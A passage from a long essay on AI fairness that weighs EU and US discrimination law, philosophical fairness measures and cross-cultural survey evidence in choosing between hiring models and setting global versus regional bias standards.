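In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. A supplier that breaks the principles can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

Some corrections don't conflict with the rule. If a story generator keeps making its Jewish characters financiers, a developer can defend removing that link on the grounds that it makes the model more accurate. A hidden instruction to make half of all fictional engineers women is harder to defend, because it deliberately changes representation. The developer could reduce the risk by making the instruction visible or letting users turn it off. Such an instruction might also help the developer comply with China's rules against discrimination in AI services.

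The rule covers only what federal agencies buy, so a company can sell a different version to everyone else. But maintaining two versions costs money, so a company that wants federal contracts may drop the correction everywhere. The rule could then affect what users in other countries see, even though it has no legal force there.

### What the EU requires and permits

The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, so developers of such software must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Colorado dropped a similar duty. The Act's 2026 amendments kept the duty but postponed the rules for hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027.

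A developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity to test for ethnic bias. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. This ban does not cover sex or age, so testing for those biases is easier.

The AI Act adds an exception for processing sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. It originally covered only developers of high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendments extended it to deployers and to developers of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, a standard the European Commission had proposed to loosen. A developer must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

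These conditions suit some corrections much better than others. A developer could use ethnicity data to compare X, Y and Z, or to reweight its training examples, and then delete the data. Separate cut-offs for each ethnic group would require the employer to know each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model, which the exception is unlikely to allow.

The exception also doesn't authorise anyone to treat applicants differently by group. To do that, an employer needs to rely on the rules on positive action, which allow EU countries to adopt measures to prevent or make up for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The directives give this permission to member states, so a private employer needs a basis in national law, such as the one German law provides.

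Two Court of Justice rulings from 2000 show how much room EU law leaves for correcting under-representation. In *Abrahamsson*, the court rejected a Swedish rule that let universities appoint an adequately qualified woman over a better-qualified man. In *Badeck*, it accepted rules from the German state of Hesse that guaranteed qualified women an interview, but not the job, where women were under-represented.

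An employer that uses its model only to choose interviewees therefore has a better case for favouring group B than one that hires directly from the model's list. But Hesse's guarantee applied to women who met the requirements of the post, and a lower cut-off would also let in people who do not meet them. Both cases concerned women in public employment, so it is less certain how the Court would treat a private employer favouring an ethnic group.

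### The options left to the developer

A developer selling the hiring model in both markets should start with corrections that improve the model for everyone, such as fixing wrong labels, collecting better information and replacing X with Y. These corrections help meet the EU's duty to reduce bias and would be hard for American claimants to challenge. Stopping there is risky, because Y still has a selection ratio of 0.36 and a European court could ask why the employer did not use Z.

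The developer could instead sell Z everywhere, on the grounds that it finds more of the suitable applicants. That has to be the real reason, because in an American lawsuit the claimant's lawyers could read the company's emails and test reports, and messages about reaching a particular racial ratio would undermine that justification. The developer would also be selling American employers a less accurate model at a time when federal agencies are unlikely to object to Y.

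Selling Y in the United States and Z in Europe would suit each authority better. But an American claimant could cite Z as a less discriminatory alternative that the developer already sells and the employer refuses to use. The employer would reply that Z is less accurate, which again raises the unsettled question of how effective an alternative must be.

The developer could also give customers both models, with test results for each group, and let them choose. An employer knows more about its jobs than the developer does and can better judge the consequences of interviewing an unsuitable candidate. However, the developer would keep its own duties under the AI Act, and in Colorado it could be held partly responsible for any use it had advertised.

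A developer that avoids this conflict by not testing for group differences could face other legal problems. In Europe, it could breach the AI Act once the rules for hiring software apply. In the United States, a claimant would have fewer documents about race to find, but the company could not show that it had looked for a better model, and an applicant's expert could still measure the gap between groups from the employer's hiring records.

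## Weighing the biases that the law leaves open

Discrimination law rarely covers a story generator's stereotypes or a dictation app's trouble with an accent. In India it may not cover a private employer's model that rejects Dalits at a higher rate than other applicants. Even where the law applies, a developer may be free to choose between models Y and Z, because an employer could have a defence for either. The developer then needs moral reasons for accepting one inequality and not another.

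The choice would be simpler if fairness required one statistical measure and made the others optional. Some philosophers think it does.

### Whether fairness requires only calibration

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven measures proposed as requirements of fairness and argues that only one, calibration within groups, could be a real requirement. He imagines a perfectly fair way of making predictions and checks which measures it fails.

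Suppose everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The best method is to use the label as the score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, so it can't treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

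In Room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
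| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Every measure in the table except the base rate differs between the rooms, because room A's coins are easier to predict. Calibration still holds, because the share of people who get heads at each score matches that score, such as 75% of those with a score of 0.75. Hedden concludes that if a perfectly fair method can fail a measure, fairness does not require satisfying it. The example goes further than the impossibility theorems, which apply only when base rates differ.

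Hedden also gives a reason in favour of calibration. If a score of 70% meant a 70% chance for one group and a 50% chance for another, anyone relying on the score would be treating people differently because of their group.

The obvious objection is that nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there does not affect how a coin lands. Hedden accepts this but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a measure is not always necessary. He is right, but a measure could still be necessary in some settings. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and the measures he rejects might be necessary for some of them. This is the best answer to Hedden, though it does not establish which measure matters in which setting.

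Calibration is also a weak standard on its own. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) showed in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning* that, under reasonable conditions, a model trained only for accuracy comes close to calibration within groups. A calibrated score can also be useless. In the hiring example, giving everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated, but an employer that selected everyone above 40% would take all of group A and none of group B. Hedden agrees that calibration is not sufficient for fairness.

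Calibration may not be necessary for fairness either. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring amounts to unfair bias, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. Calibration can also conflict with the law. Hedden imagines unlabeled coins in two rooms, where each coin has a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. The only way to calibrate the coins' scores is to take into account which room they are in. Hedden would be inclined to do so, but if the rooms were ethnic groups, an employer that did the same would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

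If Hedden is right, no gap between groups under Y or Z proves that either model is unfair. But he distinguishes a fair prediction from a just use of it, and accepts that a developer sometimes has good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm because of its consequences.

### What unequal errors are evidence of

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives more weight to errors. She argues that equal precision and calibration concern what to believe about someone with a given score, while fairness is mostly about how to treat that person, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Airport security staff search many innocent travellers because missing one terrorist could be disastrous, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one.

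Fairness requires striking this balance the same way for each group, so Hellman compares the groups' ratios of false positive rate to false negative rate. Under model Y, the ratio is 1 in group A (20% divided by 20%) but about 0.17 in group B (5% divided by 30%). The employer seems to mind missing a suitable person less when that person belongs to group B. Under Z, group B's ratio is 0.56, which is closer to group A's.

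Hellman warns that this appearance can mislead. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, courts applying the same standard of proof should free far more of them than of 100 people arrested on strong evidence. Similarly, an employer that applies one cut-off to everyone tends to have a lower ratio in a group with fewer suitable people. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as evidence of unfairness only when the group was mistreated in the past. Hedden accepts that such gaps can be evidence too, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

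A developer who finds a suspicious ratio has two things to investigate. The first is whether the data are wrong, as they would be if managers had labelled suitable people in group B as unsuitable. The second is whether a decision based on accurate data would add to an earlier injustice, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. For example, a parole board may find that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. If it keeps them in prison longer for that reason, it makes them suffer again for a wrong that someone else did to them.

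Unequal base rates often trigger a warning under Hellman's measure, so the measure may add little to what a developer already knows from the base rates. The ratio is a good reason to investigate but a bad target, because a developer could bring it to 1 by making more mistakes. Starting from Z, selecting another 70 unsuitable people from group B would do this without helping any suitable applicant.

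Compounding injustice is a stronger idea, but it is hard to apply in hiring because nearly every qualification partly reflects earlier advantages. An employer that ignored all such qualifications could not tell who can do the job. Hellman asks decision-makers only to hesitate before using such data, and she does not say how much accuracy they should give up.

### Looking beyond the single decision

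Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between fairness measures seems inescapable because researchers treat fairness as a property of one isolated decision. They look for the fairest decision rule while taking as given the inequalities that existed before the decision and the penalties that follow it.

Green's main example is the decision to jail defendants before trial. A perfect risk score would satisfy calibration and equal error rates at once. But Green argues that past and present discrimination has left Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, so courts that jailed everyone with a high score would still jail a larger share of Black defendants. The courts would then be punishing people for conditions that discrimination had created.

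Green recommends first asking whether the gap in the data reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he accepts the usual fairness methods. Otherwise he suggests two kinds of reform. One reduces the gap before the decision, for instance through better access to education and housing. The other makes an unfavourable decision less harmful. For example, several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, with no increase in reoffending. Green would choose a reform before asking whether an algorithm could help.

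In the hiring example, an employer could pay for training that makes more people in group B suitable, or let rejected applicants reapply after a month. Either might do more good than replacing Y with Z.

A developer cannot reform schools, however, and somebody still has to choose a model while the reforms are under way. Green's "escape" is also incomplete. He acknowledges that satisfying every measure in an unequal society is impossible, though lower stakes make the conflict matter less. Hedden reaches similar advice by comparing algorithms to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poorer drivers. The best response may be to keep the charge and cut poorer people's taxes, but he admits that whoever sets the charge may have no power over taxes.

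### Four ways to weigh Y against Z

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, criticizes most definitions of algorithmic fairness for reflecting the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare. A developer taking this approach would ask how each mistake affects the person who suffers it.

**Least total harm.** The simplest approach is to add up the harms and choose the smaller total. Y wrongly rejects 160 people and wrongly selects 140, while Z wrongly rejects 140 and wrongly selects 190. Let w be the harm of one wrongful rejection divided by the harm of one wrong selection. Z is better if

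140w + 190 < 160w + 140

which simplifies to w > 2.5. Moving from Y to Z saves 20 wrongful rejections in group B and adds 50 wrong selections, so it is worthwhile only if one wrongful rejection is worse than 2.5 wrong selections.

If "selected" means invited to an interview, w is probably well above 2.5, since a wrong selection wastes an hour or two and a wrongful rejection can keep someone from getting a job. If it means hired, w may be lower, because a bad hire can cost months of pay and harm customers, while a good applicant who is rejected may soon find work elsewhere.

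The calculation also assumes that the employer can take everyone the model selects, which is 680 people under Y and 750 under Z. Suppose the employer has only 680 places and fills them by lottery from Z's list. On average it would take 145 suitable people from group B, five more than under Y, but only 363 from group A, 37 fewer. Z would then produce more mistakes of both kinds, so it would cause more total harm than Y for any positive value of w.

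**Priority to the worse off.** Adding up harms treats a loss as equally bad whoever suffers it. Many philosophers think a loss matters more when it falls on someone who already has less. If harm to group B counts double, the 20 wrongful rejections count as 40. Z is then better if 40w > 50, so the threshold for w falls to 1.25. If harm to group B counts triple, the threshold falls to about 0.83.

This turns Hellman's advice to hesitate into a numerical weight, but the argument doesn't determine whether that weight should be two or ten. Group membership is also only a rough guide to who is worse off. A rejected lawyer in group B may be richer than a cleaner in group A, and a developer that knows only the group averages can't identify such cases.

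**The strongest complaint.** In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up harms across people. He holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A developer applying this idea compares individual complaints one at a time and asks whether anyone's complaint against a model is stronger than every complaint against the alternative.

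Both models reject 100 suitable people in group A, who therefore have no reason to prefer either. The 20 people in group B whom Y rejects and Z would select have a reason to prefer Z. If selection means an interview, each of them may miss out on a job under Y, while each interviewer loses only a few hours under Z. No interviewer's complaint is as strong as theirs, so Z is the better choice however many interviews it wastes. If selection means a job, the losses from all 50 extra bad hires add up because the same employer bears them. That would give a small firm a serious complaint if it might go bankrupt, but not a large firm.

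A developer who compares single complaints instead of adding up harms might ignore a stereotype that reaches millions of people, because one story about a Jewish financier does little harm to any one reader. The comparison should at least count every instance of the stereotype that the same person encounters over the years.

A developer can also compare the model with the human practice it replaces. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, cite studies in which algorithms did better than people. One estimated that a hiring algorithm would have helped applicants from racial minorities compared with the existing recruitment process. The evidence from courts is less clear. Another study they cite found that requiring judges to consider risk scores reduced pretrial detention only temporarily, with no promising reduction in the racial gap. These studies concern particular prediction tools,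 so they are weak evidence about a language model that ranks applicants.

Suppose the recruiters the model replaces missed 80 of the 200 suitable people in group B. Y misses 60 and Z misses 40, so both are improvements, but comparing them with the recruiters doesn't show which to choose. That comparison can also make a shared model look better than it is. If five employers have different recruiters who each miss 30% of suitable people in group B, and their mistakes are independent, all five reject about 1 suitable person in 400. If all five employers use Y on the same application, they all reject the same 30%.

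The human comparison is therefore most useful for deciding whether to use a model at all. The case for Z over Y is strong at the interview stage if the employer can interview everyone selected. For final hiring, the case depends on the cost of a bad hire and the weight given to group B, and it largely disappears if the number of places is fixed.

### When a trade-off is "fair enough"

Reasonable people will disagree about those weights, and Bambauer and Zarsky argue that regulators should accept this. They complain that lawmakers demand accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without saying which comes first, and then criticise companies for whichever they gave up. They cite a medical review that criticised one set of heart-risk scores for placing too many Black patients in lower-risk treatment and another for placing too many in higher-risk treatment. Each criticism may be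 right, but a developer can't infer a general rule from them.

Their first question is whether to differentiate between people at all. The alternative is to pool them and use a lottery, a queue or equal shares. The United States awards some visas by lottery and bars health insurers from charging people more for existing illnesses. Pooling makes sense when the differences between people are small, when the available data measure them badly, or when equal treatment matters more than picking the best candidate.

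A lottery for 680 places among all 2,000 applicants would give both groups the same chance, but it would select only about 238 suitable people, compared with Y's 540. This gives the employer a good reason to differentiate between applicants, although it could use a lottery among those whose scores are too close to tell apart. A matchmaking service has less reason to let a model rate couples by caste, since it could show users everyone who meets their stated wishes, in random order.

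If differentiating is justified, the next rule is that needless flaws deserve blame. A flaw is needless if the developer knows of it or could reasonably discover it, and could fix it without making the model significantly less fair in another way. Bambauer and Zarsky count inaccuracy as a form of unfairness, along with bias, opacity, openness to manipulation, and large differences in treatment based on trivial facts. Model X has such a needless flaw. Replacing it with Y prevents 20 wrongful rejections but adds 10 wrong selections, so keeping X makes sense only if a wrong selection is more than twice as bad as a wrongful rejection.

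Some flaws come from how people use a score. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that many of the false positives in the COMPAS dispute came from treating every score above "low" as grounds for detention. A court could instead release low scorers, require bail or electronic monitoring for those in the middle, and detain only people who score 9 or 10. An employer could likewise give applicants with middling scores a short work test.

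Bambauer and Zarsky's main claim is that once a developer has removed the needless flaws, "almost any conscientious and well-considered decision" about the remaining trade-offs is fair enough, unless the law has set a priority. They want companies to record their reasons, and they suggest that regulators offer legal protection in exchange for radical transparency.

The claim is persuasive as a rule about punishment. It would be unfair to penalise a company for choosing either Y or Z if nobody had told it which to prefer. The rule also encourages companies to look for trade-offs instead of hiding them.

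It is a much weaker test of justice, partly because the company judges its own case. The employer suffers from wrong selections, while rejected applicants suffer from wrongful rejections and may never learn of them. An employer might sincerely decide that a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrong selection and choose Y, while a panel of applicants might decide that it is three times as bad and choose Z. Both would have considered the matter carefully, but only the employer gets to decide. Publishing the reasons helps if someone without a stake in the answer can challenge the weights.

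Careful reasoning can also reach an unjust result. Suppose a developer documents that few Dalits pay for its product and that reducing caste bias would delay the release by a month. It concludes that the bias is acceptable. This is a conscious trade-off, and Indian law may set no clear priority for a private employer. But the gap in the law is hardly evidence that Dalits' interests count for less. A developer should therefore add a limit to Bambauer and Zarsky's rule. A trade-off is not fair enough if it discounts a harm because the people who suffer it spend little or are unlikely to sue.

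### What a developer owes to those who bear the bias

Even a justified choice leaves some people worse off. If the developer releases Y, 60 suitable people in group B lose an opportunity because of the model's mistakes, and the reasons for choosing Y do not make up for their loss.

The developer's first duty to them is to keep working on the errors. Hellman points out that greater accuracy reduces both kinds of mistake, as well as the difference between groups. She suggests letting a model use race to decide which other facts are relevant. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not Black ones. She argues that this, unlike using separate cut-offs, need not count as disparate treatment in American law. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that including race carries a significant legal risk, so collecting better information about group B's qualifications is a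 safer start.

The developer should also reduce the harm from the remaining mistakes. Mayson (2019) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that courts should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. A defendant wrongly rated high-risk would then receive help they did not need, which is far better than being wrongly jailed. In hiring, the equivalent is to give rejected applicants a second chance through a test. Testing all 1,320 people whom Y rejects would take about eight tests for each suitable person found, so the developer could recommend testing only those just below the cut-off, whatever their group.

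Helping other members of the group does not compensate those who were misjudged. Hellman imagines an exam that gives a poor grade to 22 of 38 well-prepared men but only 6 of 66 well-prepared women. Unprepared men who never took the exam may benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that does not help the men with the wrong grades. By the same reasoning, a donation to a charity for group B would not compensate the 60 people Y wrongly rejects. A remedy for the whole group makes more sense for stereotypes, because they can harm everyone in it.

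People can protect themselves only from a bias they know about. If a speech recogniser makes more errors with Glaswegian accents, its developer should warn users in Glasgow and tell courts and hospitals to check its transcripts before relying on them. A warning helps a job applicant less if they have no other way to apply, so the developer also needs to tell the employer, who can provide another way.

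Finally, the developer should check whether the bias disadvantages the same people each time. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen résumés and another to score interviews, and both have Y's error rates but make mistakes independently. A suitable person in group A has a 64% chance of passing both, compared with 49% for one in group B, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points with one model to 15 with two.

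## Choosing between one worldwide standard and regional versions

Choosing between models Y and Z requires judging whose losses matter more, and people in Lyon and Lucknow may judge differently. A developer that sells one model in both cities has to decide whether to apply its own judgment everywhere or follow local views.

### Four policies

| Policy | Hiring model | Story generator |
|---|---|---|
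| Strictest rule everywhere | Sell only Z | Block every stereotype that any market's rules forbid |
| Local rules in each market | Sell Z in the EU and Y where the law accepts it | Follow each country's law and customs |
| Common minimum with local variation above it | Test every version for caste, sex and ethnic bias, then choose Y or Z by market | Block degrading stereotypes everywhere but vary names, dress and settings |
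| Settings left to users or deployers | Offer both Y and Z | Let each user choose how stories portray people |

Applying the strictest rule everywhere is the simplest policy to run, because the developer builds and tests only one model. Companies that have to meet strict EU rules often find it cheaper to follow them worldwide, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. The policy also protects people whose local laws offer little protection. A Dalit applying to a private Indian employer would be assessed by a model tested for caste bias, even if no Indian law required the test.

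The drawbacks of applying the strictest rule everywhere fall on markets where it isn't required. Suppose the developer has one customer in each of ten countries, each with 2,000 applicants like those in the hiring example, and only three of the countries require Z. Using Z instead of Y in the other seven selects 140 more suitable people and 350 more unsuitable ones. The policy cannot work when rules conflict, as American and Indian rules on separate cut-offs do, because then no single rule is the strictest. For a story generator, the strictest rule may be the heaviest censorship, and one government's ban on a topic would remove it for readers everywhere.

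Following local rules avoids those conflicts and respects what each country has decided through its own politics. But every version needs its own tests. Repeating the *StereoTales* test for ten regional versions in ten languages would take 284,400 stories. Local rules also give developers little guidance on matters the law doesn't cover. A developer could sell a carefully tested model in Europe and an untested one to private employers in India, and Indian applicants would get the worse product because of where they live. Many jobs also cross borders. If a firm in Dubai recruits in Kerala with a Californian model, three sets of rules could arguably apply.

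A common minimum limits how bad any local version can be. EU discrimination law works this way. Its directives set a minimum level of protection and member states add to it, as Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out a similar structure for chatbots. Some rules apply to every deployment, including a ban on using the company's models for persecution or for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Above that minimum, versions can differ, as in an Estonian pilot that adapts ChatGPT to the local school curriculum.

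Deciding what belongs in the minimum is difficult because a minimum that includes very little protects hardly anyone, and one that includes a lot turns the policy back into a worldwide standard. OpenAI's announcement gives no limit for differences in error rates between groups, so it would not help a developer choose between Y and Z.

Letting users or deployers choose gives the decision to the people who know most about how the model will be used. This works well when the person who chooses also lives with the result, as when someone asks for stories set in a Tamil village. It is a poor arrangement when the choice mainly affects other people, as when an employer chooses between Y and Z or a matchmaking site switches on a preference for same-caste couples at the expense of its Dalit members. The developer also still has to choose a default, which becomes the standard for the many people who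 never change a setting.

### Maps that change with the viewer's country

Google Maps has adapted to local rules for years. Bensinger (2020) reported in the Washington Post article *Google redraws the borders on maps depending on who's looking* that people in India saw Kashmir inside a solid Indian border, while people elsewhere saw dotted lines marking a dispute. Indian law makes it an offence to publish a map that contradicts the official one. Since February 2025, Google Maps has also shown "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to users elsewhere.

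This lets Google operate legally in countries whose governments contradict each other, and outsiders can compare the versions. But an Indian viewer sees a contested claim as settled and may not know that others see something different.

Language models are harder to adapt in this way. A border is a stored record, so engineers can keep a version for each country and check them all. A language model has no single record for Kashmir, and the subject may come up in a travel plan, a translation or a poem. Albergotti (2026) points out in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can sometimes remove their restrictions. A developer also has less excuse for one-sided text than for a one-sided label, because a paragraph has room to explain who controls each part of Kashmir and who claims it.

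The comparison with maps is weakest for decisions about people. Google's map shows everyone in India the same border, whereas a biased hiring model disadvantages some Indians compared with others. So although country-specific maps work tolerably well, they give little reason to accept country-specific standards in hiring.

### How far people disagree about fair treatment

*Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno et al., 2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. Participants chose the most appropriate fairness measure for hiring salespeople, giving awards for student art and rewarding employees. The options were equal numbers from each group, equal selection rates, equal false negative rates, and equality in both kinds of error. The French most often chose equal numbers, while the Japanese and Americans most often chose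 equal false negative rates. Chinese answers varied with the situation but leaned towards equality in both kinds of error. Participants' country made more difference to their choices than their gender or religion did.

These results are less solid than you would expect from the sample size. Sasaki and colleagues analysed only the 1,533 people who got at least half of the comprehension questions right, and just 241 of them were French. The researchers also acknowledge that some French participants may have picked equal numbers because it was the first option and the easiest to understand.

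In the hiring example, Z satisfies the measure that Americans preferred, because it misses 20% of suitable people in both groups. Y satisfies none of the four measures, yet it is easier to defend in an American court. A developer that wants to follow "the local standard" must therefore decide whether that means the country's law or its people's opinions.

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Across the World*, had more than 65,000 people in 60 countries make real decisions about money. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* explains the set-up. Two workers did a job, and one received six dollars and the other nothing. A participant then decided whether to share the money between them. Some participants learned that luck had determined who got the money, and others learned that it had gone to the better worker. For a third group, sharing used up part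 of the money.

Around the world, people accepted inequality more readily when it came from better work. Countries differed mainly over inequality that came from luck. Norwegians usually redistributed money that someone had received by luck, while Chinese participants did so much less often. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the study, reports that most people in China and India also opposed redistributing wealth gained by chance.

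This disagreement could affect the choice between Y and Z. If group B has fewer suitable applicants because its members grew up near worse schools, that is bad luck for them. Someone who thinks inequality due to luck is unfair has a reason to prefer Z, while someone who accepts it may be content with Y. However, the experiment involved pairs of workers, not social groups, so it can't show how Norwegians or Indians would judge a hiring model.

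### Whose views models already reflect

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that today's models do not start from a neutral position. This makes a worldwide standard harder to defend. The study, led by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose the best of four replies to each, which the researchers had selected to express different values. For instance, one reply to someone grieving might draw on religious faith and another say that healing takes time.

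People within every country differed widely in their preferences, but nearly all of the 21 models leaned towards secular values and towards self-expression over security when they answered the same requests in English. The range of the models' answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found a similar lean in personal advice. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, and varied the user's country and language. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers from the same countries. The gap reached 1.85 points on women's careers after marriage. The exception was Japan, where the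 models treated users as more collectivist than Japanese people report being, perhaps because the training data contain an outdated stereotype.

The size of these gaps is uncertain. The survey questions only roughly match the dilemmas, with views on divorce standing in for views on arranged marriage, and the two AI judges that scored the 840 replies agreed only moderately.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested the reliability of such measurements by asking 12 models ten survey questions in 30 wordings. In 42% of the usable combinations of model and question, noise from wording and chance exceeded the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions could move a model as far as the distance between two countries. This is a good reason not to rank models by culture, but the shared lean still appeared in the results. Two models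 refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten, including four from China, all fell on the self-expression side.

Telling a model the user's country reduces its cultural bias but doesn't remove it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which naming the country brought later GPT models closer to local values for 71% to 81% of countries.

### When the same words mean different things

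Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* that changing the list of groups is not enough to localise an American fairness method, because such methods assume American conditions. They draw on 36 interviews, mainly with scholars and activists who work with marginalised communities in India.

One such condition is that the data describe people reasonably well. About half of India's population was offline at the time, mostly women, rural people and tribal communities. Many women shared a phone with relatives, so one account could combine the behaviour of several people. Another condition is that journalists, courts and regulators will expose a harmful system. The interviewees described companies trying out poorly tested systems on Indians who had little chance of redress.

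Replacing "race" with "caste" in an American test would fix neither problem. For example, comparing selection rates by caste among online applicants leaves out people who could not apply online. The interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and internet access has grown since they took place. But they suggest that a version for India needs local data and a complaints process that works, as well as a local list of groups.

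Countries can also use the same words while disagreeing about principles. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares how courts approach AI in China and in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. All want AI to be free of bias. Courts in the three common law countries object to bias because it violates the rights of the person the tool misjudges. Chinese judicial policy treats bias mainly as a threat to social harmony, because unfair or inconsistent rulings may lead to complaints and unrest. Chinese courts therefore use a national database that shows judges how others decided similar cases.

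Suppose a sentencing tool is slightly too harsh on a small group whose members rarely complain. On the common law view, this wrongs each of them. On the Chinese view as Lim and Akdemir describe it, the harm might seem minor until it caused discontent, while different sentences for the same crime in two cities would be a pressing problem. Lim and Akdemir rely largely on official documents and acknowledge that Chinese judges may comply only superficially. They deliberately chose systems with different political foundations, so British and German courts probably differ much less.

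A developer writing a common minimum should state it as a test with a definite result, such as requiring that changing only the surname on a résumé not change its score. Nearly everyone can agree to "no unfair bias", so a specific test is a better way to find out who actually agrees.

### Whether disagreement means that no standard is correct

Some philosophers conclude from moral disagreement that no moral standard is objectively correct. J. L. Mackie argued that differences between moral codes are easier to explain as products of different ways of life than as better and worse perceptions of the same moral facts. Relativists hold instead that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of a particular society. On either view, neither the Norwegian nor the Chinese view of luck is objectively correct.

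Disagreement alone does not prove this, since people also disagree about questions that have answers. People disagree about inequality partly because they disagree about facts, such as how much redistribution costs. But large differences between countries remained even when Almås and colleagues told participants the source of the inequality and the cost of sharing. This gives Mackie's argument some support, though lasting disagreement could also mean that many people are mistaken.

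Even so, relativism is a poor guide for a developer. If a society's standards determine what is right, Indians who opposed untouchability while most of their society accepted it were wrong by definition. The philosopher Bernard Williams also pointed out that a relativist can't consistently say that everyone should respect other societies' standards, because that is itself a standard for all societies.

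Whether or not a correct standard exists, a developer can ask who has the authority to impose one. A doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking and still have no right to confiscate the cigarettes. Gabriel (2020) makes a similar argument about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he holds that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live. Even if a developer found the true morality, it could not prove it to everyone, so building it into a powerful model would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel suggests looking instead for principles that people with different beliefs can each accept for their own reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

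Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that current training methods do not provide this authority. They examine crowdsourcing moral views, training on human feedback and training on a written constitution. In their view, when reasonable people disagree about a question, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a model's answer is correct or makes that answer politically legitimate.

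Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, propose treating alignment as a matter of dealing fairly with competing claims. Telling a model to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, does not settle what to do when people's interests conflict or justify the result to those who lose. Gabriel and Keeling would instead use principles that emerge from a fair process. In hiring, applicants as well as employers would have a say in how bad a wrongful rejection is. No such process exists for a model with users in a hundred countries. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also calls for fair public deliberation, but expresses only the hope that better ways of involving people will develop.

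The argument that a developer lacks the authority to set a standard for everyone is more useful to it than relativism, because the argument holds whether or not a correct standard exists. But it can't justify doing nothing, since any released model imposes some standard, even one copied from a local majority. A developer without that authority should make as few of these decisions alone as it can and leave people room to choose differently. It can still refuse to build a caste filter, because refusing doesn't force anyone to change their mind about caste.

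### A minimum based on human rights

Gabriel gives three reasons for looking beyond each country's own principles. Some oppressive practices have wide local support, reasonable standards can clash across borders, and a global technology can't easily be split into national versions. He considers human rights the most promising common ground, because people have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

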